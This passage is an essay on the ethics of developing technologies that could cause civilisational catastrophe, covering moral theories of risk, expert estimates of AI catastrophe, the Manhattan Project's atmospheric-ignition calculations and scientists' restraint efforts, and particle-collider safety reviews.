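# The ethics of pursuing technology that risks civilisational catastrophe, and the case for restraint among its developers

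## The two questions and the moral views behind the answers

Some technologies could bring large benefits but might also destroy civilisation or end humanity. Nuclear weapons were the first, in the 1940s. Scientists and philosophers have since raised the same worry about engineered pathogens, certain physics experiments, self-replicating machines and superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The ethics of pursuing these technologies is both a topic in moral philosophy and a practical matter for the people who work on them.

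The first question is whether anyone may pursue a technology that might cause a civilisational catastrophe. The second is whether the people who build and promote such a technology need restraint norms in addition to the law and their own consciences. A restraint norm is a shared expectation in a field that its members will not do certain work, will delay it, or will not publish it.

If the answer on permission is a flat "no", norms need only help enforce the ban, and if it is a flat "yes", they have almost no role. Many developers answer "yes, if careful", which depends most on norms because each developer judges its own carefulness while everyone else is exposed to the harm from a mistake. Suppose ten companies each decide that a 1% chance of disaster is acceptable, and the chances are independent. Together they impose a chance of about 9.6%, which perhaps none of them would have accepted.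 Care also takes time, and a company that takes it can lose to one that doesn't. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies (the firms that train the most capable general models) described this "intense competitive pressure" against slowing down alone in a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). A conscientious engineer controls only a small share of the total risk. Law covers more of it, but often comes after the technology and applies only within national borders.

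### Catastrophe, risk and expected value

An existential catastrophe is an event that ends humanity or permanently destroys most of what its future could have been. The idea owes much to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *Existential Risks* (2002) defined an existential risk as one where the bad outcome would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years would be horrible, but it would fall outside this definition because humanity could recover. Vold and Harris (2021), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?*, list other definitions that include the collapse of global civilisation or suffering on an astronomical scale. They found only one author who restricts the term to extinction.

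Bostrom also holds that a risk exists whenever people cannot rule out the bad outcome, even if it later turns out to have been physically impossible. That seems right, since people have to decide with the knowledge they have at the time. He also argues that trial and error fails when the risk is extinction. A society can permit cars or medicines, watch for accidents and tighten the rules, but nobody gets a second attempt after extinction, so all the care in "yes, if careful" has to come beforehand. The same reasoning underlies the precautionary principle, a family of rules for acting against a serious threat before anyone knows its probability.

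Imposing a risk means exposing other people to a chance of harm, whether or not the harm occurs. A drunk driver who gets home without hitting anyone has still imposed a risk. The usual way to weigh such chances is to calculate the expected value, by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results.

Suppose a new technology has a 99% chance of saving 500 million lives and a 1% chance of killing all 8 billion people on Earth. The expected number of lives saved is 495 million (0.99 × 500 million), and the expected number of deaths is 80 million (0.01 × 8 billion). The balance is 415 million lives in favour of going ahead, and it stays positive until the chance of disaster reaches about 5.9%. Many people will find that result alarming, though which part alarms them depends on their moral theory.

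### Harm that might never happen

Consequentialists judge acts by the value of their outcomes, or usually by expected value when the outcome is uncertain. For them, a 1% chance of killing 8 billion people is as bad as the certain deaths of 80 million, and a large enough benefit can outweigh either. Critics object that this lets benefits to some people justify the deaths of others, and that the calculation requires probabilities, which are guesses for an unprecedented technology. A consequentialist can still favour restraint without objecting to risk as such, because the right comparison covers every option, including building the same technology later. If ten years of safety work cut the chance of disaster from 1% to 0.1%, the delay would spare 72 million expected lives and would be worthwhile unless waiting caused more deaths than that.

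On a rights-based view, people have claims that a good overall outcome does not override, most plainly the claim not to be killed. It is hard to say whether this claim also covers a mere chance of being killed. If it covers only actual harm, a gambler who stakes the whole world and wins has wronged nobody, but if it covers every chance of harm, driving to work violates the rights of everyone on the road. Rights theorists mostly take a position in between, allowing small risks that people impose on one another for a shared benefit, and larger ones where the people at risk consent or the risk-taker can compensate them afterwards. An existential gamble fits these exceptions badly because a few developers impose it on everyone, and if it goes wrong nobody remains to pay or receive compensation. Of the three families of theory, this one gives the least support to the answer "yes, if careful".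 It might still permit a sufficiently tiny chance of catastrophe, but rights theorists have no agreed account of how tiny.

Contractualists call an act wrong if someone affected by it could reasonably reject the principles that allow it. They compare complaints one person at a time, so many people's small gains cannot together outweigh one person's death. Some contractualists assess these complaints before the outcome is known. At that point, each person in the example faces a 1% chance of death and, if the benefits spread evenly, about a 6% chance of being saved, so nobody seems to have much ground for complaint. But benefits rarely spread evenly, and a healthy teenager who gains almost nothing from the technology bears the same 1% risk. Other contractualists take the standpoint of whoever ends up dying, and give that person's complaint full weight even though the death was unlikely. This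 gives everyone on Earth a strong objection to the gamble, but it could also rule out air travel, because planes occasionally crash and kill people on the ground.

### Parfit's two wars

The calculations so far include only people alive now. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a war that kills everyone. Everyone can agree that each outcome is worse than the one before, but Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was greater than the difference between peace and the first war.

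On a person-affecting view, this looks like a mistake. It counts only effects on people who exist, or who will exist whatever we choose. With 8 billion people alive, the smaller war kills 7.92 billion and the larger one kills 80 million more. Measured in deaths, the difference between peace and the smaller war is 99 times the difference between the two wars.

On an impersonal view, the good lives of possible future people also count, so their absence is a loss. The 80 million survivors of the smaller war could rebuild, whereas the larger war would kill them and prevent their descendants from being born. *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (Torres, 2025) cites the astronomer Carl Sagan's estimate that 500 trillion people would be born if humanity lasted another 10 million years at a fixed population with lifetimes of 100 years. That is more than 60,000 times the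 number alive today.

Sagan's figure reverses the answer in the earlier example. A 1% chance of losing 500 trillion lives is an expected loss of 5 trillion, against 495 million saved, so the technology fails the test unless the chance of disaster is below roughly one in a million. The facts about the technology are the same, but the tolerable risk is lower by a factor of nearly 60,000 because of a view about whether people who never exist can count as a loss.

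Some writers arrive at 10^58 future lives by counting digital people living in simulations across the universe. If that many lives are at stake, even a tiny risk of catastrophe outweighs every benefit to people alive today. A conclusion that depends so heavily on a figure nobody can check deserves some suspicion, even from people who think future lives matter.

### Three positions on extinction

Torres separates the process of Going Extinct, with whatever dying and suffering it involves, from the state of Being Extinct. Nearly everyone agrees that the process would be bad if it caused suffering or cut lives short against people's will. People disagree about the state that follows. Torres imagines a catastrophe that kills more and more people over a week, getting worse with each death, and asks how its badness changes when the toll reaches 100%.

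Equivalence views hold that extinction is exactly as bad as the way it comes about, since afterwards nobody exists to suffer from it. On these views, if everyone freely chose to have no children, nothing bad would have happened. Torres counts contractualism among them, following the philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, who argues that nobody could reasonably reject a principle permitting extinction if it had no involuntary bad effects on the interests of people now alive. A technology's chance of causing extinction therefore counts as much as its chance of killing everyone violently, and no more. An equivalence theorist who also reasons by expected value could accept the 1% gamble, but holding the view does not require accepting such risks. Torres, who holds a qualified form of it, wants strong measures against such catastrophes and suggests that dying out might cause additional suffering,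 because the last people would know that nobody was coming after them.

Further-loss theorists think the badness jumps when the death toll reaches 100% of humanity. The further loss may be Parfit's missing generations, the end of art and science, or the disappearance of the only known moral agents. The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick thought even a universal and voluntary refusal to have children would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes". Anyone who thinks the losses are enormous should tolerate very little risk and be patient. A ten-year delay uses up about a millionth of Sagan's 10 million years, so it is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than about one in a million.

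The weak point in that argument is the word "humanity". Bostrom has used it to mean intelligent life originating on Earth. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill extend "human" to any descendants of at least comparable moral status, including non-biological ones. As Torres points out, under these definitions humanity might count as having survived even if a superintelligence killed every person and carried on. Two developers could both promise to avoid human extinction and mean very different things, which is a practical reason for any norm in the field to specify who has to survive.

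Pro-extinctionists think matters improve at 100%, because a world without people would be better than one with them. Their reasons include the amount of suffering in human life and the damage people do to other species. Almost none of them want anyone killed. The philosopher David Benatar, for instance, accepts extinction only through people choosing not to have children. So most pro-extinctionists would object to a gamble that might kill 8 billion people, for much the same reasons as an equivalence theorist. They differ over the aftermath, which pro-extinctionists would not count as a loss. Simon Knutsson (2022) considers a milder view, that extinction is merely less bad than continued existence, and applies it to a biotechnology that could greatly reduce illness at some risk of ending humanity. Knutsson argues that people with this view may take part in the decision like anyone else, through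 research, advice and public argument. An open society seems to have no grounds for excluding them. But this means two scientists who agree on every fact can, in good conscience, disagree widely about how much risk is acceptable.

### How likely researchers think an AI catastrophe is

Applying any of these views requires an estimate of the probability of catastrophe. For AI, the newest expert estimates come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which surveyed a standing panel between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The survey asked about catastrophes directly caused by AI in which more than 10% of the world's population die within five years. The estimates depended heavily on the speed of AI progress.

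| Median expert's probability of an AI catastrophe | by 2030 | by 2050 | by 2100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| If AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If AI progress by 2030 is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

"Slow" here means AI that remains a capable assistant, and "rapid" means AI that can match or surpass the best humans at both cognitive and physical work. The chance of a sudden extinction should be lower than these figures, because most catastrophes that kill a tenth of humanity would leave survivors. But the definition leaves out a future in which people stay alive but permanently lose control of the world, which could well be an existential catastrophe.

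The main estimates for extinction itself are older. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, one question was how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Among the 1,321 people who got that wording, the median answer was 5% and the mean 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The gap suggests that a minority gave very high estimates, and VentureBeat reported that one participant in ten gave at least a 25% chance to outcomes on the scale of extinction. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists individual estimates from effectively zero to 99.9%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that insiders' own estimates, often 10% or 20%, became a public controversy in September 2026.

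The 5% figure is reasonably stable under rewording, at least among the people surveyed. AI Impacts, the group behind the survey, defends the figure in its *FAQ* on the grounds that four different wordings produced similar medians, three of 5% and one of 10%. One of those wordings had respondents divide their probability among five kinds of long-run outcome. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* reports a median of 5% and a mean of 9% for the "extremely bad" outcome, and a median of 10% and a mean of 23% for the "extremely good" one.

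The answer varies a great deal between groups. *Views on AI Existential Risk* also reports a mean answer of 50.5% from the audience of a public event at Harvard, who were asked an adapted version of the question before the event began. People who attend an event on AI risk are not a random sample, and the wording, answer format and date were also different.

Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey in which a University College London team asked more than 4,000 researchers what worried them most about AI. Only 3% named existential risk, according to a secondary account, Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026). This is consistent with the 5% figure, because someone can put the chance of extinction at one in twenty and still worry more about misinformation. But it suggests that surveys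 that ask specifically about extinction make it look more central to researchers' thinking than it is. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports a related complaint, that focusing on speculative futures draws attention away from harms AI already does, such as discrimination and the loss of privacy.

More basically, Vold and Harris note that nobody can test such probabilities against experience, because the event has never happened. Respondents also mean different things by "doom", and many give no time frame. The 2023 answers predate three years of very fast progress. The surveys are decent evidence that many people in the field take the danger seriously, but they give little support for any particular number. That may be enough for the question of permission. The difference between 2% and 10% hardly matters on the impersonal calculation, because both are far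 above its limit of one in a million, but it decides the case on the person-affecting calculation, where the limit is 5.9%.

A few surveys ask what people would do about the risk rather than how likely it is. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers in one survey favour slowing or stopping frontier AI development. For *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, had US national security practitioners compare the chance of an AI catastrophe with the highest chance at which they would still push to keep the American lead in AI. Of these practitioners, 61% put the chance of catastrophe at or above their own limit.

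## The Trinity test and the fear of igniting the atmosphere

The atomic bomb was the first technology to make the question of permission urgent. On 16 July 1945 the scientists of the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme to build the bomb, exploded a device in the New Mexico desert in a test called Trinity. Three years earlier some of them had asked whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone on Earth. They calculated that it would not, went ahead, and were right. *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) treats Trinity as the one striking precedent for a choice to risk everything on the planet, because the people in charge did not know for certain that the atmosphere would not ignite.

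### Could the air burn?

In the summer of 1942, Robert Oppenheimer, who later ran the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, gathered a few theorists in Berkeley. One of them, Edward Teller, was already thinking about a hydrogen bomb, in which a fission explosion, powered by splitting heavy nuclei such as uranium, would heat heavy hydrogen until its nuclei fused and released still more energy. Teller wondered whether the same heat could fuse the nitrogen in the air. If that released enough energy to heat the next layer of air to the same temperature, the reaction would spread around the world. There was a similar worry about the hydrogen in seawater.

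Oppenheimer took a train across the country to tell Arthur Compton, a senior physicist on the project. The two men talked at Compton's holiday home in Michigan. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) reports that they concluded only further experiments could confirm that the air was safe. Meanwhile Hans Bethe, who had worked out how fusion powers the Sun, found that two nitrogen nuclei were very unlikely to get close enough to react, because their positive charges repel each other. In a 1991 interview printed in *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis* (Horgan, 2023), Bethe recalled that this finding quickly convinced Teller, and also Oppenheimer when he returned from Michigan.

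The best-known version of the calculation dates from after the test. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller completed their report, LA-602, in August 1946, though Häggström writes as if the physicists had it before Trinity. Konopinski and Teller apparently wrote an earlier report in 1943. The wartime reasoning was probably similar, but its exact form is uncertain.

The three physicists compared how fast hot air would gain energy from fusion with how fast it would lose energy. They assumed that two nitrogen nuclei would fuse into magnesium and helium and release 17.7 million electronvolts, roughly a tenth of the energy from splitting one uranium nucleus. Nobody had measured how often this reaction happens, so in their most pessimistic calculation they assumed that nuclei reacted every time they touched. To estimate the energy loss, they calculated how fast hot electrons in the air would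 give off X-rays. Air is transparent to X-rays, so this energy would escape instead of heating the surrounding air.

They called the losses divided by the gains the "safety factor". At a factor of 2, the air loses energy twice as fast as fusion supplies it, and the burning can spread only if the factor is below 1. The factor stayed above 1 at every temperature, and its lowest value was about 1.6. The historian Alex Wellerstein, commenting on Horgan's article, puts the temperature at that lowest value at many tens of billions of degrees Fahrenheit, compared with tens of millions at the centre of the Sun. No bomb then under consideration could have come close to that temperature.

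The three physicists concluded that it was "unreasonable to expect" the reaction to spread. They left open a distant possibility that the air could burn in some more complicated way, and said that the complexity of the argument and the lack of experiments made further work "highly desirable". They also warned that even a reaction that died out within a few hundred metres might contaminate the atmosphere enough to cause a worldwide catastrophe.

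In the early 1950s, other physicists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure these reactions and found fusion less likely than the 1946 report had assumed. For security reasons, nobody told the experimenters directly why the measurements mattered. In 1951, before the first hydrogen bomb test, Teller had another group redo the calculation from first principles, and it reached essentially the same conclusion.

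The danger was therefore never real. But, as Bostrom argues, people have to judge a risk by what they know at the time, and in July 1945 the physicists had a strong theoretical argument and no measurements of the key reaction. Bethe felt completely certain, but Wiescher and Langanke think nobody could call ignition impossible without the measurements. The pessimistic assumptions make Bethe's confidence easier to defend, since a measurement was much more likely to lower the estimated danger than to raise it.

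### Compton's three in a million

In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview with Compton in a Sunday supplement, *The American Weekly*. By Buck's account, Compton would have stopped the project if the calculated chance of destroying the Earth had been above about three in a million, and it was slightly lower. She also quoted him as saying it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity.

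If the story is true, Compton's limit of three in a million was probably the first numerical limit set on a risk of human extinction. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a chance of three in a million meant about 7,000 expected deaths, which looks small compared with the tens of millions being killed in the war. If we also count the 500 trillion future people in Carl Sagan's estimate, the expected loss is 1.5 billion lives. So whether Compton's limit was cautious depends on how much weight we give to future people.

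There are good reasons to doubt that the limit ever existed. In *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, published in Nautilus, the science writer Philip Ball notes that many of Buck's quotations repeat Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word, and wonders how much of the interview took place. Bethe thought Buck had misunderstood Compton, and insisted that ignition "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible". Horgan gives a different figure, one in three million, which is nine times smaller. The physics also produces a ratio of losses to gains rather than a probability. To derive three in a million from that ratio, somebody would have had to estimate the chance that the calculation was wrong, and none of these accounts describes anyone doing so.

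However, Bethe may have remembered less concern about ignition than there was. He told Horgan that Compton had never seen the calculations and was still troubled years later. Wellerstein suspects that by 1991 Bethe was tired of the subject and played down how much concern had remained in 1945. Just before the test, Enrico Fermi jokingly offered to take bets on whether the air would catch fire. When the flash came, the chemist James Conant, one of the project's overseers, thought for a moment that it had. Compton probably did worry about ignition, but there is too little evidence to say that the project ever applied a limit of three in a million.

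Very few people had a say. Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear war planner, reportedly found no evidence that the scientists had raised the matter with the civilian government. Hitler, however, did hear of a similar danger. Albert Speer, his armaments minister, had asked the physicist Werner Heisenberg whether a fission chain reaction might continue without limit, and got no clear answer. According to Speer, Hitler was "plainly not delighted". But Nautilus attributes the weakness of the German effort to the scientists' doubts that they could deliver a bomb in time to affect the war.

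The Trinity team could rehearse for fallout, a smaller danger, and plan for mistakes, but for ignition it had only the calculation to rely on. *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (Carr, 2021) describes a rehearsal in May 1945 in which the team blew up about 100 tons of TNT laced with radioactive material to see how the material would spread. The army also had 144 soldiers and 140 vehicles ready to evacuate local people. These people had no say, and the army had prepared a press release that would have told evacuees an ammunition dump containing gas shells had exploded.

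### Castle Bravo and the limits of expert calculation

On 1 March 1954 American scientists tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, in the Marshall Islands. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) uses the test to argue against trusting such calculations too much. The designers expected about 5 megatons and got three times as much, over 1,000 times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The fuel contained two forms of lithium, and they had assumed that only lithium-6 would contribute, but lithium-7 contributed even more energy. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Experiment in Annihilation*, the blast was too strong for the measuring instruments to record its full effects. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died within months.

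The Bravo designers spent longer on their calculation than the 1942 group spent on ignition, and they knew more about fusion. Ord wants the chance of a major calculation error to be below 1% before anyone relies on a result like this, and he doubts that the ignition work met that standard.

The comparison with Bravo is useful but imperfect. The Bravo team was predicting a yield, so an error in either direction would have made the prediction wrong. The ignition report set an upper limit, and Konopinski, Marvin and Teller chose the more dangerous assumption wherever they were unsure. Such a limit can hold despite many errors, but it may fail if the calculation omits an important process. The Bravo team made that mistake with lithium-7, and Konopinski, Marvin and Teller admitted the same gap when they mentioned other ways of burning. One serious error doesn't show how often experts make such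 mistakes, but even a small chance that a calculation is flawed can far outweigh a stated probability of a few in a million.

The online essay *Security Mindset in the Manhattan Project* defends the scientists because Bethe, Teller and Oppenheimer did the calculations and reviewed them together instead of assuming that things would work out. It argues that not checking would have been grossly negligent. Ord also credits them for checking, but notes that wartime secrecy ruled out external review and that the scientists badly wanted the bomb to work. He suggests that the project could have appointed one group to make the strongest case against going ahead and another to study the problem independently. Both steps were possible in secret, and an organisation that employed about 125,000 people at its peak could easily have staffed them.

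### The German bomb

Many of the scientists joined the project because they feared that Germany would get the bomb first. In 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Britain, wrote a memorandum on a "super-bomb" as powerful as 1,000 tons of dynamite (reproduced in *The Beginning of the Nuclear Age* (2020)). They warned that no effective shelter existed and that the best reply to a German bomb would be "a counter-threat with a similar bomb". Frisch later explained that the idea was fairly obvious, so some German scientists had very probably had it too and were working on it.

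Someone who thinks the bomb is bad can still accept this argument, which requires only that Hitler being the sole owner would be much worse than both sides having one. Ord considers the argument reasonable given what people knew at the time. Germany had started early and had the industrial capacity, since it spent more on the V-2 rocket than the United States spent on the Manhattan Project.

But the argument only justifies having a bomb to deter Germany, which Frisch and Peierls recommended even if Britain never meant to attack anyone with it. It has trouble justifying a real risk of extinction, as Compton recognised in his remark about the Nazis, because humanity could eventually recover from a Nazi victory. However, if Teller had been right that a bomb could ignite the atmosphere, a German test would have been just as deadly, so quitting would not have made anyone safe unless the Allies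 also warned the Germans.

The argument depends above all on facts about the rival. Germany had given up on a full-scale bomb programme in 1942, but the Allies didn't know that. Ord finds it puzzling how little they spied on a programme that was their main reason for building the bomb. Their ignorance was also dangerous because it could prompt work on other weapons. In 1943 some American scientists feared that Germany might poison Allied food supplies with radioactive material, so they began working out how to make such weapons themselves. They stopped when further analysis suggested that a German attack was unlikely.

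In late 1944 an American intelligence mission in newly liberated Strasbourg found papers showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. Germany surrendered in May 1945, ten weeks before Trinity, but the work did not slow down. Its main purposes were now to end the war with Japan and to strengthen the American position against the Soviet Union. Carr describes how the Potsdam Conference set the test's timetable, because President Truman needed to know whether the bomb worked before negotiating with Stalin. These may have been good reasons, but they differed from those that had persuaded many scientists to join, and the government never asked the scientists to decide again.

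Meanwhile the race had helped to create another rival, the Soviet Union. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British team, passed it detailed designs, and Stalin ordered a rapid expansion of the Soviet project after Potsdam, as *The atomic bomb* (2026) recounts. Einstein, who had signed a letter in 1939 urging President Roosevelt to act, told *Newsweek* in 1947 that if he had known Germany would fail to build a bomb, "I would have done nothing."

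### Rotblat leaves and the others stay

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had come to Los Alamos with the British team, left at the end of 1944 after learning that the Germans had abandoned their bomb project. He is usually described as the only scientist to leave the Manhattan Project on grounds of conscience. In a 1985 essay, *Leaving the Bomb Project*, he recalled that he had joined, like Frisch, to deter Hitler. He had already been shocked in March 1944, when General Leslie Groves, the project's military head, remarked over dinner that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets.

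Rotblat also asked colleagues why they stayed. The most common reason was scientific curiosity about whether the theory was right, and those who gave it thought the debate about using the bomb could come afterwards. Others hoped the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. A smaller group agreed that the work should have stopped once the German threat was gone, but feared that taking a stand would hurt their careers. Rotblat thought most of his colleagues were content to leave the moral question to somebody else.

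Rotblat was not a neutral witness, but several of those who stayed described themselves in similar terms. Richard Feynman said decades later that the original reason for the work had been Germany, and that after Germany's defeat it never occurred to him to reconsider. Robert Wilson, who led the laboratory's experimental physics division, later wished he had left then. Oppenheimer told a government hearing in 1954 that when scientists see something "technically sweet" they go ahead, and argue about what to do with it only once it works.

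These accounts suggest a weakness in relying on individual conscience. The scientists had thought hard about whether to join, but nothing later forced them to reconsider, and by 1945 they were absorbed in the work and close to success. A simple rule might have helped, such as promising at the start to think again if Germany dropped out.

Rotblat's departure had no visible effect on the bomb project, which had thousands of other scientists. His example could not persuade them to leave, because the security officers let him go only on condition that he kept his real reason from his colleagues. The official reason was that he was worried about his wife, who was still in Poland.

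### Szilard's campaign for secrecy

The earliest attempt at restraint came before the project existed. In 1933 the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction, in which each splitting nucleus releases neutrons that split more nuclei. He saw at once that it might make a bomb possible, and he assigned a patent on the idea to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. After German chemists discovered fission in December 1938, Szilard expected other physicists to have the same idea and tried to persuade them not to publish. A bad cold delayed him, and within about a week Fermi, Oppenheimer and the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie had each seen the possibility.

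Ord recounts how Fermi, who wanted to publish, argued with Szilard and Teller in New York in March 1939 until he agreed to go along with the majority. Ord thinks this was a good way to avoid what philosophers now call the unilateralist's curse, the tendency for a risky act to happen too often when any one of several people can do it alone.

Joliot-Curie had not agreed to any vote. Szilard asked the Paris group to hold back, but it published in *Nature* on 18 March and again on 22 April. The second paper reported that fission releases enough neutrons for a chain reaction. A week later, German officials held a secret meeting on fission, and the German war office began a secret project. Joliot-Curie wanted credit for his team's work, but there was also a principled case for publishing. Niels Bohr argued that science should stay open and rise above national disputes.

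Szilard later had more success in keeping results secret. Fermi held back measurements showing that graphite works well in reactors. The Germans had measured graphite's properties wrongly and relied instead on heavy water from a single plant in Norway, which the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. In May 1940 Szilard also persuaded the physicist Louis Turner to delay a paper containing the basic idea of a plutonium bomb. Eventually the American government took over and systematically stopped publication of key results.

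It is hard to say how much the secrecy campaign achieved. Soviet physicists published correct graphite measurements in an American journal in 1940, and the Germans apparently never noticed. The Germans also worked out the plutonium idea independently by July 1940. The secrecy itself led Soviet scientists to guess that there was an American bomb project, because the names of leading physicists had disappeared from the journals. The campaign probably slowed Germany somewhat, but it limited only the sharing of knowledge and did nothing to restrain the building of the bomb. Szilard was also pushing for the bomb to be built, and had arranged the letter that Einstein signed.

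### The Franck Report and the Szilard petition

By 1945 some scientists wanted to limit how the government used the bomb. In June a seven-member committee at the project's Chicago laboratory, chaired by the physicist James Franck and including Szilard, sent the War Department what became known as the Franck Report. The committee argued that the United States could not keep its monopoly for long, and that a surprise attack on Japan would destroy other countries' trust and start an arms race. It therefore recommended that the government first demonstrate the bomb in a desert or on a barren island, in front of observers from many nations.

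Officials passed the question to four of the project's leading physicists: Oppenheimer, Fermi, Compton and Ernest Lawrence. Within days they replied that they could propose no demonstration likely to end the war and saw no acceptable alternative to military use. All four had spent years making the weapon work, and they had very little time to consider the alternative. They may still have been right, since a failed demonstration could have encouraged Japan to fight on.

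Szilard then wrote a petition to Truman, and 70 people at the Chicago laboratory signed the final version, dated 17 July. It asked the president not to use the bomb unless Japan had received detailed terms and refused to surrender, and even then to weigh the moral responsibility and the danger of an arms race. At Los Alamos, Oppenheimer discouraged Teller from circulating it. Szilard sent it through official channels, and Groves held it until 1 August, five days before the bombing of Hiroshima. Truman was at Potsdam and almost certainly never saw it.

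Neither effort changed the decision. The government had already spent nearly $2 billion, and the people behind these efforts had no power to withhold the weapon they had built. After the war, some of the Chicago scientists had more success in public. In December 1945 they started the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which still warns readers about nuclear war. Ord calls it a major legacy of the scientists' strategic thinking.

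## Particle colliders and very small chances of ending the world

In 1999 physicists again had to ask whether an experiment might destroy the Earth, this time without a war to justify the risk. Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island was about to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which collides gold nuclei at almost the speed of light. Some people worried that it might create black holes. The physicist Frank Wilczek tried to reassure them in *Scientific American*, but he also mentioned another possible danger, particles called strangelets. He thought a strangelet disaster was "not plausible", but *The Black Hole Case* (2009) traces the whole controversy to this comment.

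A strangelet is a hypothetical lump of matter that contains strange quarks as well as the up and down quarks in ordinary nuclei. If strangelets were stable and had a negative charge, one might attract a nucleus, absorb it and keep growing until it had turned the Earth into a ball about 200 metres across. The second fear was that a microscopic black hole might swallow the planet, and the third was vacuum decay. Empty space may not be in its lowest energy state, and a violent enough collision might start a change to a lower one that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.

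The main reply to all three fears is the cosmic-ray argument. Cosmic rays are fast particles from space that have been colliding with planets, stars and one another for billions of years, often at much higher energies than any collider can reach. If such collisions could destroy planets or stars, astronomers should see the damage.

### The safety reviews

Brookhaven's director asked four physicists, including Wilczek, to review the dangers. They finished in September 1999 and revised their work in 2000. In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues found two of the three easy to dismiss. Even on generous assumptions, gravity in a RHIC collision would be 10^22 times too weak to form a black hole. For vacuum decay, they updated a 1983 calculation and estimated that about 10^47 comparable collisions between iron nuclei had already happened close enough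 for the effects to have reached us. RHIC would produce about 2 × 10^11 collisions in ten years, so they put the chance of disaster below 2 × 10^-36, or below 2 × 10^-26 if they counted only past collisions between nuclei as heavy as gold.

Strangelets were harder to rule out. Jaffe and colleagues thought theory alone excluded a disaster, because it required four unlikely things at once: strange matter would have to be stable, small lumps of it would have to last, they would need a negative charge, and the collider would have to make one. They also pointed to the Moon, where about 10^28 collisions between iron nuclei have done no visible harm. But a cosmic ray hits the stationary Moon at high speed, so any strangelet it made would keep moving fast and probably break up. RHIC's beams meet head-on, so a strangelet made there might move slowly enough to survive.

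Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, tried to close this gap by considering the rare head-on collisions between cosmic rays in space. Slow strangelets from these collisions would drift into the gas that forms new stars and later destroy those stars in explosions like supernovae. Astronomers see only a few supernovae per galaxy in a thousand years, which limits the chance of a disaster over RHIC's ten years to one in 50 million. This argument also has a gap, because a strangelet that lasted slightly more than a ten-millionth of a second could do its damage at RHIC but would decay in space long before a star formed. Jaffe and colleagues conceded that there was "no totally satisfactory, totally empirical limit".

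The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, revived the debate in 2008. In *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) estimated that past cosmic-ray collisions were equivalent to 100,000 LHC research programmes on the Earth and 10^31 across the visible universe. Most public worry was now about black holes, because in some theories with extra dimensions of space the LHC could make tiny ones.

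Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, answered this worry with a series of arguments. Microscopic black holes should evaporate almost instantly, as Stephen Hawking predicted. If they didn't, most would carry an electric charge, and charged ones made by cosmic rays would have stopped inside the Earth and the Sun, yet both have survived. The remaining possibility is black holes that are both stable and neutral, which no worked-out theory predicts. Giddings and Mangano calculated how fast these would grow. In some versions of the extra-dimension theories, they would do no serious harm before the Sun died. In the versions where they grow faster, they would also have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to trap them, but astronomers have observed such stars that are more than a billion years old.

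Neither LHC paper gave a probability of disaster, though *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano mentioned a probability of less than 10^-40 at an Oxford conference. According to Actu Alt Plus' *10 millions de milliards de collisions au LHC* (2026), physicists have since searched LHC collisions from 2016 to 2018 for black holes, found none, and excluded them up to 88% of the available energy.

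### Kent's arithmetic

In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003), the Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent complained that nobody seemed to have seriously examined how improbable a catastrophe must be before an experiment may go ahead. He multiplied the RHIC limits by the world's population, then about 6 billion. For the supernova limit, this gives 2 × 10^-8 × 6 × 10^9 = 120 expected deaths. The table shows the same calculation for the other strangelet limits.

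| Evidence and assumption | Upper limit on the chance of disaster in ten years | Expected deaths at that limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Moon, if iron nuclei at low energies can make strangelets (Jaffe and colleagues) | 1 in 50 billion | 0.12 |
| Supernovae, if the Earth's destruction is fast (Dar and colleagues) | 1 in 50 million | 120 |
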